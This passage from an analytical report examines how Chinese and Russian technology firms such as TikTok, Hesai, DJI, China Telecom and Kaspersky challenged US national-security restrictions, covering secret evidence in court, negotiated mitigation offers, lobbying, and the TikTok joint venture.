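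Secrecy may also have mattered more in Congress. Legislators attended classified briefings before passing the law by 352 votes to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. TikTok argued that Congress should have published findings explaining why it had singled TikTok out, but the D.C. Circuit held that Congress has no duty to compile the kind of record an agency must. The Supreme Court later concluded that Congress would have passed the law because of data collection alone, citing a House committee report and the public debates, which can't show what persuaded members in the closed sessions.

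Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result despite his constitutional objection to secret evidence. He was "pleased" that his colleagues had ignored the classified file, and he suggested that Congress or the committee that oversees federal court rules might consider the problem. He stressed that his views were tentative because the court had only two weeks to resolve the case. His opinion isn't a precedent against secret evidence. It doesn't help TikTok much either, because he thought the public record supplied a "compelling reason for concern".

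The Supreme Court therefore left open whether judges may uphold a ban on a company based on evidence the company can't see. Lower courts have been more permissive. In cases about terrorism designations and sanctions, the D.C. Circuit has for decades let the government defend its decisions with classified material that only the judges read.

### China Telecom and the evidence that no court tested

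China Telecom's American subsidiary needed an FCC licence to carry international calls and data. While the FCC was considering whether to revoke it, the government said it intended to use classified evidence from electronic surveillance of the company. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs such surveillance, lets the target ask a judge for disclosure. China Telecom asked, but the district judge refused and ruled that the surveillance was lawful.

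The FCC then revoked the licence in 2021. The surveillance material "informed" that decision, according to a brief by China Telecom (2022). The D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation in December 2022 in an opinion by Judge Edwards (2022), again on the unclassified record. A Chinese state entity owned most of the parent company, and Chinese law obliged it to cooperate with the authorities. The judges thought this was enough, and said the FCC didn't have to wait for the risk to materialise.

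The D.C. Circuit (2022) dismissed China Telecom's separate appeal for disclosure as moot because the judges had upheld the revocation without considering the classified evidence, which left no live dispute about it. They also vacated the order that had refused disclosure, so it can't serve as a precedent.

The outcome is convenient for the judges but frustrating for the company, because an agency can consult secret evidence when it makes a decision, defend the decision in court with public evidence, and never have to show the company the rest. This does no harm if the agency would have made the same decision without the secret evidence, but nobody outside the government can check whether it would have.

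A similar case followed, but it involved no dispute over surveillance. According to the D.C. Circuit (2023), Pacific Networks and its subsidiary ComNet, which China also owned, had promised when they got their licences to take "all practicable measures" against unauthorised access. The FCC revoked the licences in 2022, partly because it thought the companies had been less than candid. The judges agreed that regulators needn't accept safeguards from a company they don't trust and can't fully monitor. The D.C. Circuit later compared the rejection of TikTok's safeguards to this case.

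### Ralls, Xiaomi and Luokung

Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought several wind-farm projects in Oregon in 2012, near a US Navy training area. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign takeovers, ordered it to stop work, and President Obama then ordered it to sell. Neither order disclosed the evidence behind it. In July 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that this violated due process. The court said that before depriving Ralls of its property, the government had to tell it about the planned action, show it the unclassified evidence, and give it a chance to respond.

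The judges did not require the government to disclose anything classified, or question the president's view that the purchase was a threat. Ralls won a right to take part in the process, and settled the case in 2015. A firm with this right can learn nearly everything in the government's file if it is mostly unclassified, but might learn only that the file exists if all of it is classified.

Xiaomi, the phone maker, got relief much faster. In January 2021 the Defense Department put it on a list of "Communist Chinese military companies", which would have barred Americans from investing in it. Xiaomi sued within about two weeks. On 12 March Judge Rudolph Contreras granted a preliminary injunction, which suspends a restriction while the case continues. Courts grant one only if the company seems likely to win and would otherwise suffer lasting harm. The department had relied on an award that the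 Chinese state had given Xiaomi's founder and on the company's investments in 5G and artificial intelligence. Hundreds of other Chinese business people had received the same award, and the technologies were standard in consumer electronics. Contreras granted a similar injunction to the mapping company Luokung on 5 May, and later that month the government agreed to take Xiaomi off the list.

Any stronger secret evidence the department may have had about either company did not keep the listings in force. Judges willing to uphold a restriction on public evidence alone may also suspend one when the public evidence is weak.

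### The section 1260H list

By then, Congress had created a new list. Section 1260H of the 2021 defence authorisation act requires the Defense Department to name, every year until the end of 2030, "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, as Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026) explains. Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) reports that the June 2026 edition added dozens of companies, including some of the largest publicly traded firms in China.

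In December 2024 Congress required the department to publish unclassified reasons for each listing, which gives listed firms more to answer in public. Congress also let the department submit classified information to the judge alone (ex parte and in camera) when a firm sues, so firms can expect secret evidence to be part of the litigation.

Hesai makes laser sensors that help cars detect their surroundings. The U.S. Defense Department listed it as a Chinese military company in January 2024 without warning or a chance to respond, according to Todd's *Litigators of the Week* (2026). Hesai sued, and the department issued a new designation in October 2024. In July 2025, a judge at the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) upheld the listing, though Hesai persuaded him on one point of interpretation. Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military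 Company* (2025) reports that he rejected the department's reading of the phrase "to the Chinese defense industrial base" because it would have made those words meaningless.

He also declined to decide whether Hesai should have had a hearing. He reasoned that any violation was harmless because Hesai hadn't shown that the lack of a hearing had hurt its case. This standard is hard to meet for a firm that hasn't seen the evidence, because the firm has to explain how it would have answered points it doesn't know about.

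In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit unanimously reversed him. It held for the first time that companies have a right to due process before a section 1260H designation becomes final, according to *James Tysse Named Litigator of the Week by The American Lawyer* (2026), an announcement by Akin, Hesai's law firm. The practical benefit to Hesai is less clear, because the appeal concerned the October 2024 designation. The D.C. Circuit (2026) noted that the department had since published the June 2026 list, which named Hesai again and this time gave reasons.

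The drone maker DJI won less. The department first listed it in October 2022 and renewed the designation in January 2025. DJI told the district court that officials had relied on outdated statutory language, ignored evidence it had submitted and given it no meaningful notice. It lost, and the law firm White & Case concluded that challengers need the right factual record to overcome judges' deference. On 14 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the district court's decision, reversed one part and sent the case back (Garcia, 2026, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*). DJI is still on the list (McNabb, 2026, *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*). Caixin's *U.S. Appeals Court Orders Review of Pentagon’s DJI Designation* (2026) called the result a "procedural victory", which seems fair.

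WuXi AppTec, a Chinese pharmaceutical services company, got the clearest win. On 7 August 2026, Chief Judge James Boasberg temporarily barred the department from enforcing WuXi's designation. He found factual defects in all three of the department's reasons for the designation, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). The ruling is preliminary, so WuXi could still lose.

### Why firms usually lose

| Case | Main claim | What the judges relied on | Result | Filing to main ruling |
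|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ralls | No access to the evidence | Due process principles | Right to see unclassified evidence | 22 months |
| Kaspersky | Bill of attainder | Public hearings | Lost | 11 months |
| Huawei, section 889 | Bill of attainder, due process | Public legislative record | Lost | 11 months |
| Huawei, FCC rule | FCC exceeded its powers and reasoned badly | Public comments and FCC explanations | Lost | 18 months |
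| TikTok, 2020 orders | President exceeded his powers | Text of the emergency powers law | Won | Under 3 months |
| Xiaomi | Arbitrary listing | Department's stated reasons | Preliminary injunction | 6 weeks |
| Luokung | Arbitrary listing | Department's stated reasons | Preliminary injunction | 2 months |
| China Telecom | Risk too speculative | Unclassified FCC record | Lost | About a year |
| TikTok, 2024 law | Freedom of speech | Public filings | Lost | 8 months |
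| Hesai | No warning or hearing | Due process principles | Won on appeal | 27 months |
| DJI | Arbitrary listing, no notice | Mixed grounds | Partial reversal, still listed | 22 months |
| WuXi AppTec | Arbitrary listing | Department's stated reasons | Preliminary injunction | Within 2 months of the June 2026 list |

One explanation for the losses is judicial deference, where courts accept the government's security judgement if it is reasonable. Another is that the government had enough public evidence to win anyway. Most of these cases make it hard to tell the two explanations apart, but some help distinguish them.

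Whether a firm wins depends on the strength of the government's reasons as well as on judicial deference. In the Xiaomi, Luokung and WuXi cases, judges owed the Defense Department deference but still suspended its listings when the stated facts didn't hold up.

Strong public evidence can't fully explain the government's wins either, because some judges never really weighed it. Kaspersky lost before either side had to prove anything. In the TikTok case, Judge Ginsburg wrote that the result would be the same "even if we resolved every supposed factual dispute in TikTok's favor". A more accurate explanation is that deference lowers the amount of evidence the government needs. A well-prepared government can usually meet that lower standard without disclosing its secret evidence, but it still has to offer some evidence.

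The subject of the evidence also seems to matter. The Defense Department lists companies for their present ties to the Chinese military or state, and a company can contest claims about those ties more easily than a prediction about a foreign government.

When a technical dispute is about whether a safeguard is good enough, judges may treat it as a question of how much risk to accept, and a firm's expertise then counts for much less. TikTok and the government disagreed about whether Oracle, an American software company, could review the app's source code well enough to catch tampering. Judge Ginsburg called this "a matter of judgment, not of fact" and deferred to the government. Huawei's argument for testing equipment failed in much the same way.

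The outcome may depend even more on who imposed the restriction. All three acts of Congress in the table survived, whereas decisions by agencies and presidents had mixed results. An agency has to explain its decisions and stay within the powers Congress gave it. In 2020, two courts halted President Trump's restrictions on transactions with TikTok because he had exceeded his emergency powers, so they didn't need to decide whether the app was dangerous. Congress can rewrite those powers and doesn't need to give reasons. The FCC, which gave companies notice and invited their comments before making a final decision, kept winning. The Defense Department often did neither and has lost several times.

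There are only a dozen cases, and they aren't independent, because Contreras decided both Xiaomi and Luokung and the D.C. Circuit handled most of the appeals. The cases also can't show how a firm would fare if the public evidence were weak and the secret evidence strong, because no judge in the table had to decide on that basis. The terrorism and sanctions rulings suggest the firm would probably lose. The new rules for section 1260H make such a case more likely.

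### What a lawsuit can achieve without a final victory

A lawsuit can give a firm more time, but only if a judge or the government agrees to wait. The 2020 injunctions stopped the restrictions on TikTok before they took effect, and the agreed pause in TikTok's separate suit over the sale order gave the company time to negotiate. But a week after upholding the law, the D.C. Circuit (2024) refused to suspend it while TikTok appealed, noting that the parties had asked for a quick schedule to leave time for Supreme Court review. The Kaspersky ban took effect on 1 October 2018, two months before the company lost its appeal. Huawei's final designation applied for almost a year before the Fifth Circuit ruled.

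Interim relief can be hard to predict. In spring 2026, a California judge ruled for the AI developer Anthropic against the Pentagon, but two weeks later the D.C. Circuit denied the company an injunction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

Suing can also force officials to put more on the record. The government defended the TikTok law with sworn public statements that it might never have released otherwise. TikTok's lawyers cited passages in the government's filings as admissions that it had no evidence of China manipulating what Americans saw on the app or misusing their data. Those passages didn't win the case, but a company can use such material with customers, journalists and legislators. However, officials may also learn from a lawsuit where their case is weak and have time to fix it. The Defense Department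 redesignated Hesai five months after the company sued.

A favorable interim ruling gives a firm leverage. After Xiaomi won an injunction, the government dropped the listing instead of defending it further. Ralls settled only after winning its appeal. Kaspersky lost at every stage, so it had no comparable ruling to bargain with.

Losing a lawsuit can hurt other companies as well as the one that sued. The D.C. Circuit relied on its Kaspersky ruling to reject TikTok's attainder claim, and on its China Telecom and Pacific Networks rulings to reject TikTok's arguments that the risk was speculative and that safeguards would be enough. A company deciding whether to sue has little reason to consider how the precedent from a loss would affect others, so firms may bring more weak cases than is good for them as a group.

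Foreign companies may also lack the constitutional rights on which these suits depend. The Supreme Court noted that the First Amendment doesn't protect ByteDance's activities abroad. TikTok's strongest claims belonged to its Californian subsidiary and its American users. Kaspersky likewise sued through a Massachusetts company and its British parent. A firm with no American subsidiary, property or customers willing to join the case would start in a worse position.

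### Disputes that leave no judgment

Court records cover only disputes that someone took to court and didn't settle, so generalising from them is risky. A company normally has no reason to sue if it accepts a mitigation agreement, expects to lose, or fears that a lawsuit would draw attention to the accusation. Most CFIUS reviews are confidential, so outsiders seldom learn what the government demanded or how the company responded.

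These cases could give a biased picture in either direction. If firms sue only when they think they have a good case, the average restricted firm would do even worse in court than these did. But the government can also drop its weakest restrictions before a final judgment, as it did with Xiaomi, and the remaining rulings would then make its record look better than it is.

The role of secret evidence is probably the hardest thing to estimate from these records. Government lawyers who expect a lawsuit have good reason to build a public case, as the DHS lawyers did with Kaspersky. When almost all the evidence is secret, officials may prefer a private warning or a negotiated deal, and the company may never have a decision it can challenge. Judges' habit of deciding on public evidence is well documented, but we can infer little from it about how often secret evidence settles a dispute before it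 reaches court.

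## TikTok: negotiation, lobbying and a forced sale

Much of TikTok's response to US restrictions took place outside the courts. From 2019, when CFIUS sent ByteDance its first questions, the company negotiated with officials, lobbied politicians and mobilised its users. It lost its case against the 2024 law, but Americans can still use the app, and ByteDance still owns almost a fifth of the business that runs it.

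### The Project Texas offer

Project Texas was TikTok's plan to isolate its American service from ByteDance. The company wrote it up as a draft mitigation agreement about 90 pages long and sent CFIUS the last version in August 2022. A redacted copy appears in the *TikTok Inc. v. Garland Joint Appendix* (2024), a collection of papers from the Supreme Court case.

A new subsidiary called TikTok U.S. Data Security, or USDS, would look after Americans' data on Oracle's servers, and the government could veto its key managers. The draft divided the data into three classes. ByteDance could see protected data, such as passwords and personal details, only under tight limits. It could still receive public data, meaning anything users chose to make public, and "excepted" data, which included encrypted usernames, phone numbers and email addresses. Oracle would inspect the source code, including the recommendation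 engine that picks each user's videos. In January 2023 TikTok executives told a group of academics that seven bodies would oversee parts of the plan, as Perault (2024) recounts in *What Happened to TikTok's Project Texas?*

The offer also let the government shut the service down, a power that TikTok called a "kill switch". According to TikTok's own witness, it applied if the company ran unreviewed source code or broke the rules on protected data. Press accounts describe a broader power. The Sun Journal, for example, reported that officials could use it if they felt the app remained a threat. Officials wanted to act on their own intelligence assessments, and they said the draft didn't let them.

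TikTok says officials stopped discussing the draft seriously after August 2022 and wouldn't explain why. According to a TikTok letter described by the Dayton Daily News, Paul Rosen, a senior Treasury official, told the company in March 2023 that the draft was insufficient, that ByteDance would have to sell, and that the source code would have to leave China. The government gave fuller reasons in 2024, when it had to defend the new law in court. Under the draft, some American data would still have gone to China and ByteDance executives would still have directed the American business. Officials also thought China could exert influence through the app's commercial features even if Oracle checked every line of code.

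TikTok probably lost time and money because of the silence, but it probably wouldn't have reached an agreement anyway. Officials objected mainly to ByteDance's control and didn't trust the company, and TikTok couldn't have fixed either problem by redrafting the agreement. Meanwhile, it carried out the parts of the plan that didn't need the government's cooperation. By its own count, it had spent more than $2 billion by May 2024.

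Perault, whose university centre received funding from TikTok and other companies, thinks legislators dismissed the plan without considering it. One called it a "marketing scheme", and the most significant discussion of it at a March 2023 hearing was a Texan's complaint about its name. He argues that Congress could have demanded more auditors or tighter limits on data, and that the Federal Trade Commission could have punished TikTok for breaking its public promises. But a regulator can only punish violations it discovers, and officials doubted that they would discover them. TikTok's own secrecy also hurt it. Perault notes that neither side had publicly described the plan by January 2023, so people were arguing about rumours.

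Two former employees gave Fortune (2024) an account that supports the officials' doubts. They said USDS had its own messaging system in an Oracle data centre but rarely used it, because colleagues elsewhere in the company couldn't access it. They said staff instead used a version that ByteDance controlled in China. At least one of them spoke anonymously, and outsiders can't verify the account, but the problem is plausible for any unit that has to work with its parent company every day.

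### Lobbyists, users and a presidential candidate

ByteDance reports its spending on federal lobbying in disclosure filings. The figures below come from the Daily Dot's *TikTok marks biggest lobbying year ever* for 2020 to 2024 and from the advocacy group Issue One for 2025.

| Year | ByteDance's federal lobbying | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2.58 million | Trump orders a sale |
| 2021 | $4.74 million | Talks with CFIUS |
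| 2022 | $4.94 million | Final Project Texas draft |
| 2023 | $8.74 million | Officials demand a sale |
| 2024 | $10.36 million | Congress passes the sale law |
| 2025 | $8.3 million | Trump suspends enforcement |

The total is about $40 million, roughly 2% of what TikTok says it spent on Project Texas. By 2024 ByteDance had 47 lobbyists, more than twice as many as in 2019, according to Global Business Journalism.

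None of this stopped the law. Two days before the House voted, Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Vote Tests Social Media Giant's Capitol Hill Clout* (2024) observed that record spending the year before had not held the bill back. TikTok also showed its users a pop-up urging them to contact their representatives, which produced what the D.C. Circuit called a "deluge of calls". The House passed the bill 352 to 65 on 13 March 2024, eight days after its sponsors announced it. Defeating it would have required 75 of the yes votes to switch to no, because the bill came up under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

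The campaign may have backfired, because supporters of the bill feared that a company under Chinese influence could sway American politics, and TikTok had just shown that it could flood Congress with calls. When TikTok complained in court that Congress had ignored its Project Texas offer, the judges cited the pop-up and the company's lobbying as signs that legislators knew about the offer and had found it inadequate.

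TikTok had more success with Donald Trump. He had tried to ban the app in 2020, but by 2024 he opposed a ban. ByteDance's lobbyists included a television commentator whom Trump had appointed in 2018 to chair a federal commission on war memorials. On 27 December 2024, as president-elect, Trump filed a brief with the US Supreme Court in support of neither side. It is unclear how much the lobbying contributed to his change of mind, and an app with 170 million American users was useful to a candidate regardless of the lobbying.

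### How app stores and hosting companies decided

The main prohibitions in the 2024 law applied to app stores and hosting companies, not TikTok itself, so these businesses largely determined what happened when the law took effect on 19 January 2025.

TikTok blocked its American users anyway, for less than a day. This might have been overcompliance, a reaction to nervous hosting companies, or a way of showing the incoming president how much people would miss the app. Service returned on 19 January, when the law was in force and President Biden was still in office, so some hosting companies must have been willing to take the legal risk. Apple and Google were more cautious. They kept TikTok out of their app stores until 13 February, according to Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok ban*.

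They had good reason to be cautious. The penalty of up to $5,000 a user could reach $5 billion for one million users and $850 billion for all 170 million. Trump's order of 20 January suspended enforcement for 75 days, but the Congressional Research Service noted that government lawyers had told the Supreme Court they could sue up to five years after a violation. A store that broke the law in January 2025 could therefore be sued until January 2030, a year after Trump's term ends.

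In the earlier inequality for willing compliance, q was small but F was enormous. If a store with one million users estimated a 1% chance that a later Attorney General would seek the full penalty, its expected loss was $50 million. The D.C. Circuit had predicted in December 2024 that the risk of penalties could make companies drop the app even if nobody enforced the law.

The legality of Trump's order was also uncertain. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, if the president certified significant progress towards a sale. His order didn't use this provision or mention any progress. Presidents have wide discretion not to enforce a law, but courts have sometimes struck down broad policies of non-enforcement.

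Apple and Google seem to have changed their minds because of private assurances from the Justice Department, which the press reported in February 2025. Rozenshtein (2025) describes in *Justice Department Releases Letters Concerning PAFACAA Enforcement* how a set of letters became public that July through a freedom of information request. In its letter to Apple, the department wrote that the company had not violated the law and that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against it. The reporter Charlie Savage found that Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, Akamai and T-Mobile also received letters.

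The letters' legal argument was that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with the president's constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs. In a second article, *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (2025), Rozenshtein objected that this would let a president nullify any foreign affairs law he found inconvenient. If Rozenshtein is right, a future Attorney General could argue that the waivers were worthless. A company would answer that it had relied on a written promise from the official in charge of enforcement, and Apple and Google evidently thought this was enough protection.

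Oracle had more reason than the app stores to take the risk. It hosted the American version of TikTok, so it would have lost a customer by stopping, and it later became one of the buyers.

### The joint venture

Trump renewed the pause several times. His September 2025 order extended it by 120 days, to 23 January 2026, Search Engine Journal reported. The parties closed the deal just before the deadline and created a company called TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC.

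Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX each own 15%. The smaller new investors include Michael Dell's family office, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). TechInformed, citing a memo from TikTok's chief executive, reports that the new investors together own 50%, affiliates of existing ByteDance investors own 30.1% and ByteDance owns 19.9%. Under the law, a company counts as foreign-controlled if investors from an adversary country own 20% or more.

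Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs TikTok Order With US App Valued at $14 Billion* quoted Trump as saying President Xi had given the "go-ahead". Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations* reported that ByteDance kept a separate American company, TT Commerce & Global Services, and that some of TikTok's American staff moved there.

The result looks a lot like the plan ByteDance had proposed years before, as Gordon (2026) observed in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*. The biggest change is in ownership. The venture has the same name as the Project Texas subsidiary, and its chief executive, Adam Presser, had been TikTok's head of operations.

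| | Project Texas draft, 2022 | Joint venture, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's stake in the American business | 100% | 19.9% |
| Management | Government can veto key managers of USDS | Seven directors, one chosen by ByteDance |
| American users' data | Oracle's cloud | Oracle's cloud |
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance develops it, Oracle inspects it | Venture licenses it from ByteDance and retrains it on American data |

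The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) argued that the deal removed TikTok in the United States from Chinese control. The law's second condition is harder to meet. The president must find that the deal rules out "any operational relationship" between the American app and ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm or an agreement to share data. ByteDance still owns the algorithm's intellectual property, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service analysis. The deal's defenders can argue that a venture with its own copy of the algorithm doesn't need ByteDance's help to run it, but critics can respond that a licence is itself a form of cooperation.

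TikTok's own court filings strengthen the critics' case. In May 2024 the company told the D.C. Circuit that it could not fully separate from ByteDance. It said new engineers would need years to learn its millions of lines of code and would still depend on ByteDance's software tools, and that China would not allow the recommendation engine to be sold. The sale closed twenty months later. Unless TikTok was exaggerating in 2024, the venture probably still depends quite heavily on ByteDance.

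Some critics want tougher treatment of China. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, complained in *Newly Signed Deal Offers Pathway for Chinese Company ByteDance* (2026) that the app would stay active despite its continued ties to China. Others had disliked the law from the start. Senator Markey (2026), who had called it rushed and shortsighted, wrote to the venture in May that it had disclosed little about its safeguards.

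Investors in TikTok's competitors sued in the D.C. Circuit on 5 March 2026, arguing that the deal was illegal. A former TikTok employee then asked to join the case under a pseudonym. The investors' lawyer, Ballou (2026), wrote in *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* that the former employee can describe a "deep and ongoing operational relationship" with ByteDance. These are a litigant's allegations, and the government said it would ask the judges to dismiss the case. Only someone with a concrete injury can bring such a suit, so a president can ignore a law like this for a long time before a court reviews his conduct.

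The administration has since relaxed another restriction, a 2022 law that prohibited federal employees from using the app on government devices. In July 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that they could use it, because ByteDance no longer "owned" the app in the sense of having a controlling stake. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) ridiculed this reading. On 10 August the White House budget director, Vought (2026), withdrew the government's guidance on the ban in *Rescission of M-23-13*.

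The opinion's use of evidence may matter more than its definition of ownership. It cites a letter from the venture's own general counsel to support the claim that the venture operates independently of ByteDance, whereas officials in 2022 had been unwilling to rely on TikTok's assurances.

Congress is still scrutinizing the venture. Its security chief, Will Farrell, was due to testify before the House China committee on 15 September, according to The News International's *TikTok chief security officer to testify before US House amid regulatory scrutiny* (2026). Kommersant (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported in November that the company had unexpectedly pulled out of an earlier session with Farrell and that the committee had scheduled a public roundtable for 15 December. The venture has hired its own lobbyists, including a former State Department official from Trump's first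 term, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok US Adds New Trio of Trump-Linked Lobbyists From Valcour* (2026).

### Canada's order and its reversal

On 6 November 2024 Canada ordered TikTok to wind up its Canadian business on national security grounds. The order applied to the company's offices and staff, and Canadians could still use the app. TikTok challenged it in the Federal Court. The court never examined the merits, because in January 2026 the government and TikTok jointly asked a judge to set the order aside so that the industry minister could review the matter again (meadowlakeNOW, *Federal government asked court to set aside Ottawa's shutdown order for TikTok*, 2026).

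The second review ended on 9 March 2026. Minister Joly let the business continue under legally binding undertakings (Joly, 2026, *Minister Joly's statement on the outcome of the further national security review*). TikTok promised new controls on access to Canadians' data, better protection for minors, and an independent monitor to audit the data controls. It also promised to keep a physical presence in Canada and to invest in the country's cultural sector.

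This is a mitigation agreement with safeguards similar to some that American officials had found inadequate. Canada may have judged the risk to be smaller, or its new government may have cared more about jobs and relations with Washington. The public record doesn't show which, because Joly cited advice from the security and intelligence services without publishing it. Geist (2026), in *Canadian TikTok Ban Called Off*, thinks the original order never made sense. He argues that it copied the American approach, left the app untouched, weakened privacy enforcement and cost Canadian culture millions in support, and that the government never adequately explained it. If he is right, the lawsuit mainly kept the offices open until the government no longer wanted to close them.

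### How far TikTok's experience applies to other firms

Few restricted companies have TikTok's advantages. A third of Americans say they have used the app, so a politician who saved it could expect some of them to be grateful. China's export rules also gave Beijing a say over any sale of the algorithm, so the US and Chinese governments could bargain over TikTok. A maker of network equipment or business software would probably have had more trouble persuading a president to suspend an act of Congress for a year.

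Canada's treatment of TikTok can be roughly compared with its treatment of Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras. In June 2025, Canada ordered Hikvision's Canadian business to wind up and cease all operations. The Government of Canada's *National security decisions* lists a second review and a reprieve for TikTok but nothing similar for Hikvision. TikTok's popularity may not fully explain the difference, because the companies also differ in other ways, including the products they sell.

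The app stores and hosting companies had no special attachment to TikTok's cause, so they would probably behave similarly in other cases. Apple and Google would presumably weigh a ruinous penalty against a revocable promise in much the same way for an obscure app, but they would have less to gain by seeking assurances and might leave it out of their stores.

TikTok's history is also weak evidence about the effect of secrecy. Within days of the Supreme Court's ruling, American policy went from requiring a sale to not enforcing the requirement. The classified evidence can hardly have changed much in that time, so a new president with different priorities better explains the reversal.

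## Kaspersky: moving data abroad and leaving the American market

Kaspersky tried to win back trust by opening its code to inspection and moving customers' data out of Russia, because it lacked TikTok's popularity and eventual ally in the White House.

### What Kaspersky had to answer

Much of the case against Kaspersky reached the public through the press. In July 2017 Bloomberg reported that the company's ties to Russian intelligence were much closer than it had admitted, and in September the electronics chain Best Buy stopped selling its products. Computer Weekly's *Kaspersky shuts down data-processing activities in Russia* also mentions allegations that hackers had used the antivirus software to search for classified material. Kaspersky could deny these claims but had no access to the intelligence behind them.

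The US Department of Homeland Security rested its case on unclassified evidence, but its *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Application for a Preliminary Injunction* (2018) says that the acting secretary also considered classified intelligence before she issued the 2017 directive. Government lawyers put the classified papers in an annex and reserved the right to use them if the judge found the unclassified evidence insufficient.

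In public, officials cited the software's deep access to computers and Russia's legal power over the company. DHS argued that Russian agents could disguise malicious code as an update, withhold a needed update, or copy a file on the pretext of checking it for viruses. Russian law lets the FSB, the domestic security service, monitor traffic between a company and its users, so DHS thought Russia could exploit the software whether or not Kaspersky cooperated.

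### The Global Transparency Initiative

Kaspersky launched its Global Transparency Initiative on 23 October 2017, less than six weeks after the directive. According to Kaspersky's *Trust first* (2017), outsiders would start reviewing the company's source code by early 2018, and three "transparency centres" would open in Asia, Europe and the United States by 2020. Researchers who found the worst flaws could earn up to $100,000.

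Kaspersky made a bigger promise in May 2018, the same month that the Dutch government said it would phase out the company's software, as DW reported. Kaspersky (2018) said that by the end of 2019 it would store and process data in Zurich for customers in Europe, North America, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. It would also move the tools that turn source code into finished programs to Zurich. An independent organisation based in Switzerland would supervise the work.

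Kaspersky did move the data, about a year late. Two Zurich data centres began processing suspicious files from European users on 13 November 2018, and Kaspersky finished moving the data of its American, Canadian and some Asia-Pacific users in November 2020. Data from users in Latin America and the Middle East moved later. According to its running log of the initiative, Kaspersky postponed the software assembly move to a second phase after 2018. The log contains no record that this move took place.

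The stated costs were modest. SC Media gave an estimate of $12 million for the Swiss move in 2018, but Kaspersky's *Five years of Transparency* (2023) put spending on the whole initiative at $7.9 million. Kaspersky's *Global Transparency Initiative* gives a slightly later figure of $8.4 million, less than half a percent of what TikTok says it spent on Project Texas.

Kaspersky now has thirteen transparency centres, including ones in Bogotá and Zurich. Customers and regulators can inspect source code, updates and virus-detection rules there, and can compile a product themselves to check that it matches the one on sale. When the Rome and Utrecht centres opened, they offered only a general briefing. By June 2023 Kaspersky had briefed nearly 60 organisations, or about one a month.

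Accountants have also audited the company regularly since 2019. The main audit, SOC 2, tests whether the company's controls protect its antivirus databases from unauthorised changes. Kaspersky passed the latest one, which covered August 2025 to July 2026. Kaspersky also publishes counts of government requests. In the first half of 2026 it received 64, from Russia and four other countries, and approved them all; 63 concerned non-personal technical information.

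### Why inspection and Swiss servers fell short

Swiss servers address one American concern. Internal company documents seen by Reuters and described in Swissinfo's *Spying allegations* show that Kaspersky hoped the move would ease worries about Russian agencies monitoring data inside Russia. Files that go straight from Berlin to Zurich are harder for the FSB to intercept. But a server in Zurich is less reassuring if an engineer in Moscow can log in to it, because the FSB can pressure the engineer.

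The audits have a similar gap because they test for unauthorised changes, and a change that Kaspersky's managers made on the FSB's orders would be authorised. Source-code review could expose a backdoor, but only in the version under review, and Kaspersky can change its detection rules daily. The software could also be misused without a backdoor, since uploading suspicious files is one of its normal functions.

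| Measure | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data storage in Zurich | Interception or seizure of data in Russia | Access by staff in Russia |
| Source-code review | Backdoors in the reviewed version | Later updates and misuse of normal functions |
| SOC 2 audits | Tampering by hackers or rogue employees | Changes that managers order |
| Software assembly in Switzerland (promised) | Finished programs that differ from the reviewed code | Code that developers in Russia write |
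| Counts of government requests | Requests the company is free to disclose | Any demand it must keep secret |

Kaspersky also commissioned Kaj Hobér, a professor at Uppsala University, to assess its duties under three Russian laws on data, and published the results. DHS had relied on a different expert, Peter Maggs. Even a favourable legal opinion could have offered only limited reassurance, because the American concern included informal pressure. A company whose founder and many engineers live in Russia is exposed to such pressure whatever its legal duties are.

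### The 2024 prohibition

The 2017 directive and the law that followed covered only federal computers. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling antivirus or cybersecurity software to anyone in the United States. As Sutherland and Dempsey note, this was the first use of a 2021 rule that lets the department block foreign technology it considers a security risk.

Kaspersky had plenty of opportunity to respond. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) says the Justice Department referred the case in August 2021. The Commerce Department issued a subpoena in May 2022, met with the company twice that year, and served it with a preliminary decision in October 2023. Kaspersky gave a briefing in December, replied in writing in January 2024, and then answered follow-up questions.

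The department gave three reasons for the ban:

- Kaspersky is subject to Russian jurisdiction. Its intellectual property belongs to a Russian company, and its founder, majority owner and chief executive lives in Russia. According to the department, Kaspersky did not dispute that it must comply with FSB requests.
- The software can collect sensitive data. It runs in the core of the operating system, and its cloud service can gather a user's location, downloads, account names and some of the websites they visit.
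- Kaspersky could install malicious software on American devices or withhold the updates that protect them.

The department accepted that the products might be good at catching viruses, but said this was beside the point.

The department says it relied on the company's own documents, unclassified information from other agencies, and public sources, not on classified evidence. It withheld from the public an appendix with its detailed answers to Kaspersky's arguments and proposals, saying the appendix contained confidential business information. The appendix was addressed to Kaspersky, so the secrecy probably mattered little to the company, but outsiders can read only a summary of why the government rejected the safeguards.

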